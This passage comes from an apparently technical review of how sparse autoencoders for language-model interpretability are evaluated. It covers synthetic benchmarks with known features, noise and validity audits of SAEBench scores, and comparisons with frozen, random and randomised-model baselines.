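High-scoring models did not behave like disentangled ones either. For the four-letter strings, Zhang and colleagues took the models that did best on two of the scores and moved one latent at a time from its value for one string to its value for another. In a perfectly disentangled code, each latent would change a different letter. In the model that did best on MIG, only the first two letters changed, and in the other, only the first did.

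### Activations with 16,384 known features

For sparse autoencoders, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso left out the text and generated activation vectors directly. Their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, produces each vector in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for each of 16,384 features, with weak correlations between features. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how often the feature occurs. The most common features are hundreds of times as frequent as the rarest.
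2. Apply the hierarchy. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". If several children of one parent are active, keep one at random.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature, and scale a child's strength by its parent's.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, and add the results to a fixed offset.

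About 34 features are active in a typical vector. The vectors have only 768 coordinates, so the directions have to overlap. On average, a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with its nearest neighbour's.

Because the directions are known, one can match a dictionary to them and compute MCC from the cosine similarities. One can also compute each latent's F1 score as a detector of its best-matching feature. Random directions would have an MCC of about 0.15.

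Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs with 4,096 latents each. They used only a quarter as many latents as features because they assume that real language models also have more features than any dictionary has latents. The Matryoshka design had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching Pursuit, which selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When they made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved further while its MCC and F1 fell, so better reconstruction does not always mean that a dictionary is closer to the true features.

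The autoencoders' best average F1 was about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974. A linear classifier could therefore recover some information that the autoencoders failed to isolate.

### Noise and training trends in SAEBench

Chanin then used the synthetic model, together with real dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, to audit six scores from SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The first test measured noise, with the same five evaluations of one dictionary that showed how little RAVEL's average varies. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

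| Score | Mean | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (average of cause and isolation) | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 tasks, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
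| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is 3.93 times the standard deviation. The scores of two dictionaries, each evaluated once, should differ by at least this much before we conclude that either dictionary is better. For TPP with 50 latents, the required difference is almost as large as the score itself.

Low noise is only a minimum requirement, so the next test tracked the scores of four dictionaries during training on 1.5 billion tokens. Most of the scores rose, but SCR and TPP fell when measured with 500 latents removed. TPP fell by 0.03 to 0.06 per billion tokens. For two of the four dictionaries, SCR fell even with ten latents removed, the setting Chanin treats as standard.

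He takes the decline to imply the absurd conclusion that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. But the measured trends start only after the first 100 million tokens, so they compare longer training with shorter training. The test also relies on the assumption that a dictionary improves in every respect as it trains. That isn't certain, because the training objective favours feature absorption, which could get worse over time.

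A third test compared four Matryoshka dictionaries that differed in a single setting, which is closer to the comparisons researchers usually make. Each dictionary was trained three times. Apart from measures of reconstruction, only RAVEL and the 113-task version of sparse probing (with *k* = 1 or 5) reliably varied more between settings than between training runs with the same setting. The rankings produced by different scores were also almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. The average was 0.44 for the four dictionaries in the training test, which differed much more from one another.

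### Ranking dictionaries of known quality

The synthetic model allows a more direct test. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on it, of five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and built imitations of the SAEBench tasks from its features. For sparse probing, the probe had to detect whether a feature was active, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". Combinations allow for the possibility that a human concept corresponds to several features of the model. For SCR, one feature played the part of profession and another the part of gender. He then computed the rank correlation between each score and the dictionaries' true quality:

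| Score | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | *k* = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| | *k* = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | *k* = 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| | *k* = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| | 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| | 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does best. It also passed a control that used features so rare that the dictionary probably didn't contain them. Its correlations with MCC were weak or negative in that control, as they should be. But good dictionaries all score close to the maximum, so the scores barely distinguish them. With *k* = 16, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every dictionary, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

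Chanin leniently counts a score as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1. If the standard is F1 alone, sparse probing on single features fails at *k* = 16, and TPP ranks the dictionaries mostly in the wrong order at every setting. F1 matters to a researcher who wants latents that are active exactly when a concept is present, and none of these scores tracks it closely.

Chanin also tested SCR on a perfect dictionary, whose latents matched the first 4,096 features exactly. With ten latents removed, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. This may be partly because SCR removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary has one latent for the unwanted feature, and perhaps a few for its relatives in the hierarchy, so removing any others can only do damage, and removing 500 deletes about an eighth of the dictionary.

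The results for TPP and SCR also depend on the synthetic model. Chanin repeated the test on three variants with rarer features, more common features or more variable strengths. Among the trained dictionaries, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across the variants. But each variant had only five trained dictionaries, and the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. When he included the perfect dictionary and three deliberately damaged ones, TPP's correlation was 0.65 to 0.77 on the variants, compared with 0.18 on the original model. The correlation of −0.03 is therefore good evidence that TPP can fail, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

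RAVEL and automated interpretability cannot be tested on the synthetic data, which consist only of vectors. RAVEL needs a language model that answers questions about cities after an edit, and automated interpretability needs passages of text for another model to describe. The low noise of these two scores therefore does not show whether they track the true features, and the main check available is to apply them to random baselines.

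### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For the test against known answers, they generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with an average of 20 active per vector. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the direction of some latent.

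When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

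In a more realistic version, the frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. The frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common share *q* of the features accounts for about

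1 − 10^(−4.3*q*)

of all activations. That is 50 per cent for the top 7 per cent of features and 59 per cent for the top 9 per cent. The three weaker designs therefore missed most of the list but covered roughly half of what was active in the data. The result still counts against reconstruction as a test, because TopK recovered about five times as many features with the same explained variance.

The data were also harder than in *SynthSAEBench* in that the features were closer together. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36, more than twice the value there. But the features were independent, with no hierarchy to make absorption more likely.

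### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, along with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. They reasoned that if the usual scores measure what a dictionary has learned, the fully trained dictionaries should score much higher than the partly random ones.

They report that the baselines came close to the trained dictionaries on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The full results for the BatchTopK design, averaged over three seeds, give a more mixed picture:

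| Dictionary | What training could change | Variance explained | Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | The encoder, and the directions within limits | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | The encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The directions and activation thresholds | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

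The 0.69 for sparse probing and the 0.73 for RAVEL come from different baselines. The dictionary with frozen directions nearly matches the ordinary one on sparse probing, but it scores only 0.55 on RAVEL. An edit that changes nothing can score 0.5, so the frozen dictionary exceeds that score by only about a quarter as much as the ordinary dictionary does. The soft-frozen dictionary matches the ordinary one on RAVEL but does clearly worse on sparse probing. A researcher who looked at both scores could therefore tell either baseline from an ordinary dictionary.

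Korznikov and colleagues found similarly small gaps at a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B. For RAVEL, these comparisons are uninformative because the ordinary dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which left almost no room for a baseline to do worse. Across all models, layers and baselines, the ordinary dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't show that the dictionaries performed equally well.

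The frozen directions were not entirely arbitrary either. For the dictionary in the table, Korznikov and colleagues sampled them to vary in the same way as Gemma's real activations. The dictionary's encoder could also learn when each latent should be active. This matters most for sparse probing and automated interpretability, which depend only on when latents are active and how strongly.

### Fully random dictionaries

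An appendix to Chanin's audit separates the contributions of the encoder and the directions. He made two damaged versions of a trained dictionary of 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. In one, he kept the encoder but shuffled the directions, so each latent was active at the right times but added the wrong direction. In the other, he randomized both the encoder and the directions, and set a threshold that kept about the same number of latents active.

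| Dictionary | Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR, 10 latents | TPP, 10 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the directions had no measurable effect on sparse probing or automated interpretability. Freezing the directions is therefore a weak test of these two scores, because they depend on the encoder, which is still trained. Freezing the encoder is a better control. Korznikov and colleagues found that it lowered the sparse probing score from 0.72 to 0.64 at *k* = 1, and that only about 30 per cent of the latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

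The fully random dictionary did worse than the trained one on every score, so training improves the scores. But the random dictionary still reached 0.744 on sparse probing and 0.694 on automated interpretability, where guessing gives about 0.5. In both cases, its margin over guessing was about two-thirds of the trained dictionary's. Without this baseline, a reader might think a dictionary that scored 0.744 was weak but meaningful.

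RAVEL has the largest gap. The fully random dictionary scores 0.291, below the 0.5 for an edit that changes nothing, probably because its poor reconstructions disturb the model's other answers too. Across this study and the one with frozen parts, RAVEL scores rise from about 0.3 when neither part of the dictionary is learned to about 0.6 when one is and 0.7 when both are. The comparison is rough because the two studies use dictionaries of different sizes, but it doesn't support the view that RAVEL cannot distinguish learned directions from random ones.

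### How much a soft-frozen dictionary can learn

That view relies on the soft-frozen dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues let each direction move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. They argue that such a dictionary could hardly ever align with the model's real features. They calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 latents starts close enough to a given feature to align with it.

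The calculation concerns exact alignment, and partial alignment is much easier. Let *u* be a latent's starting direction and *v* a feature's direction perpendicular to it. Training can move the latent to

0.8*u* + 0.6*v*

which is within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. For any given feature, the nearest of the 73,728 random starting directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and moving that latent as far as the rule allows raises the cosine to about 0.67. The random part, 0.8*u*, is probably close to perpendicular to most of what the model uses, so an edit could work through the learned part alone. A soft-frozen dictionary is therefore better described as partly trained than as random.

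Stricter limits make this explanation less complete. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with minimum cosines of 0.9 and 0.95:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a given feature | Variance explained | Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
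| 1 (fully frozen) | 0.09 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The second column follows from the geometry, and the last row is for random directions of the same kind. The RAVEL score falls by only 0.05 as the minimum cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.95, although the learned part of each direction shrinks considerably. It falls by another 0.12 when the directions cannot move at all. The score therefore depends on whether the directions contain anything learned, but only weakly on how closely they match a feature. A score near 0.7 is evidence that a dictionary has learned something about the attributes, but weak evidence that any latent's direction is the one the model uses.

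Ordinary dictionaries may also stay close to their starting points for a long time. Korznikov and colleagues found that one JumpReLU dictionary had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions had changed little. They call this lazy training, a term from the theory of neural networks. It would help explain why dictionaries with different random starts share so few latents. It also makes the soft-frozen dictionary resemble an ordinary one early in training, so a close match between the two is less surprising.

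Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders as such. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap for each score. This advice is sound even if the baselines are less random than they look, provided the comparison also includes a fully random dictionary.

### Language models with random weights

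Another way to remove the structure an autoencoder could find is to randomise the language model's weights and then train the autoencoder as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models of many sizes and several ways of randomising them. In many settings, autoencoders for the randomised models had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained models.

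This is possible because a network with random weights still receives real text. Its activations depend on the word it has just read, so a latent can be active on one word or a group of words, and a language model can describe that pattern accurately. The latent reflects a regularity in the text that the network never learned. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reported that other interpretability researchers considered the result valid but partly due to the scoring procedure used.

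Interpretability scores are weak evidence of disentanglement because they reflect the dictionary and the text together, and little of how the model organises its concepts. Agreement between training runs is better evidence, since it fell sharply for the GPT-2 with random weights.

### From artificial data to real text

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe *SynthSAEBench* as a lower bound. Every feature in it is a fixed direction, the situation sparse autoencoders are designed for, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is much weaker evidence that a design will work on a real model, because some concepts in language models may occupy curved surfaces instead of single directions, and they acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

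The benchmark reproduces several findings from real models, which counts in its favour. For example, the Matryoshka design scores well despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes outperform sparse autoencoders. But some of this support is circular, because the evidence that Matryoshka dictionaries are good on real models comes largely from SAEBench, and Chanin's audit uses the synthetic model to decide which SAEBench scores to trust.

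Two groups ranked autoencoder designs differently on the same artificial data, *SynthSAEBench*. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own autoencoders, Matryoshka recovered the features worst of the four designs, with an average best cosine of 0.31 to 0.38, and TopK recovered them best, with 0.64 to 0.83. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka ahead of BatchTopK, but they did not test ordinary TopK. The two groups used different measures of recovery and probably different training settings, either of which could change the order.

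TopK's success was also not visible in Gemma, where its frozen versions came about as close to the ordinary dictionary as those of the other designs did. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its advantage was an artefact of the simplified data. But TopK may also recover more of Gemma's features without this showing in the scores. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing Gemma's features.

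Where the factors are known, learned directions can be far better than random ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a trained autoencoder's directions as the starting point for a slower method, which alternates between finding the best sparse code for each input and improving the directions. Starting from a TopK autoencoder's directions, MCC on new combinations of factors rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. Starting from random directions, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The advantage was smaller for other autoencoder designs, and the experiment had few factors. Still, the result suggests that a small gap between trained and random dictionaries on real text doesn't necessarily mean that training has learned little.

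In the older experiments, results on artificial sentences also matched results on real text only in part. Zhang and colleagues trained four of their designs on real encyclopedia entries and questions, then used the codes to classify the texts by topic. The sparse design was the most accurate on both real datasets. It had also done best on the artificial corpus of names and cities, but poorly on the one with more varied grammar, which was meant to resemble natural text more closely. Topic accuracy is only an indirect sign of disentanglement.

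Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go, so any one artificial dataset may have the wrong settings. The best available remedy is to vary the settings and rely on results that persist. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka kept its overall lead in recovering features when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, hierarchy and frequencies, although an older design had a better MCC when feature strengths varied widely. In Chanin's audit, sparse probing for single features correlated positively with MCC on all four versions of the synthetic model when the comparison included the perfect and damaged dictionaries. Among the trained dictionaries alone, the correlation was 0 on the version with rarer features.
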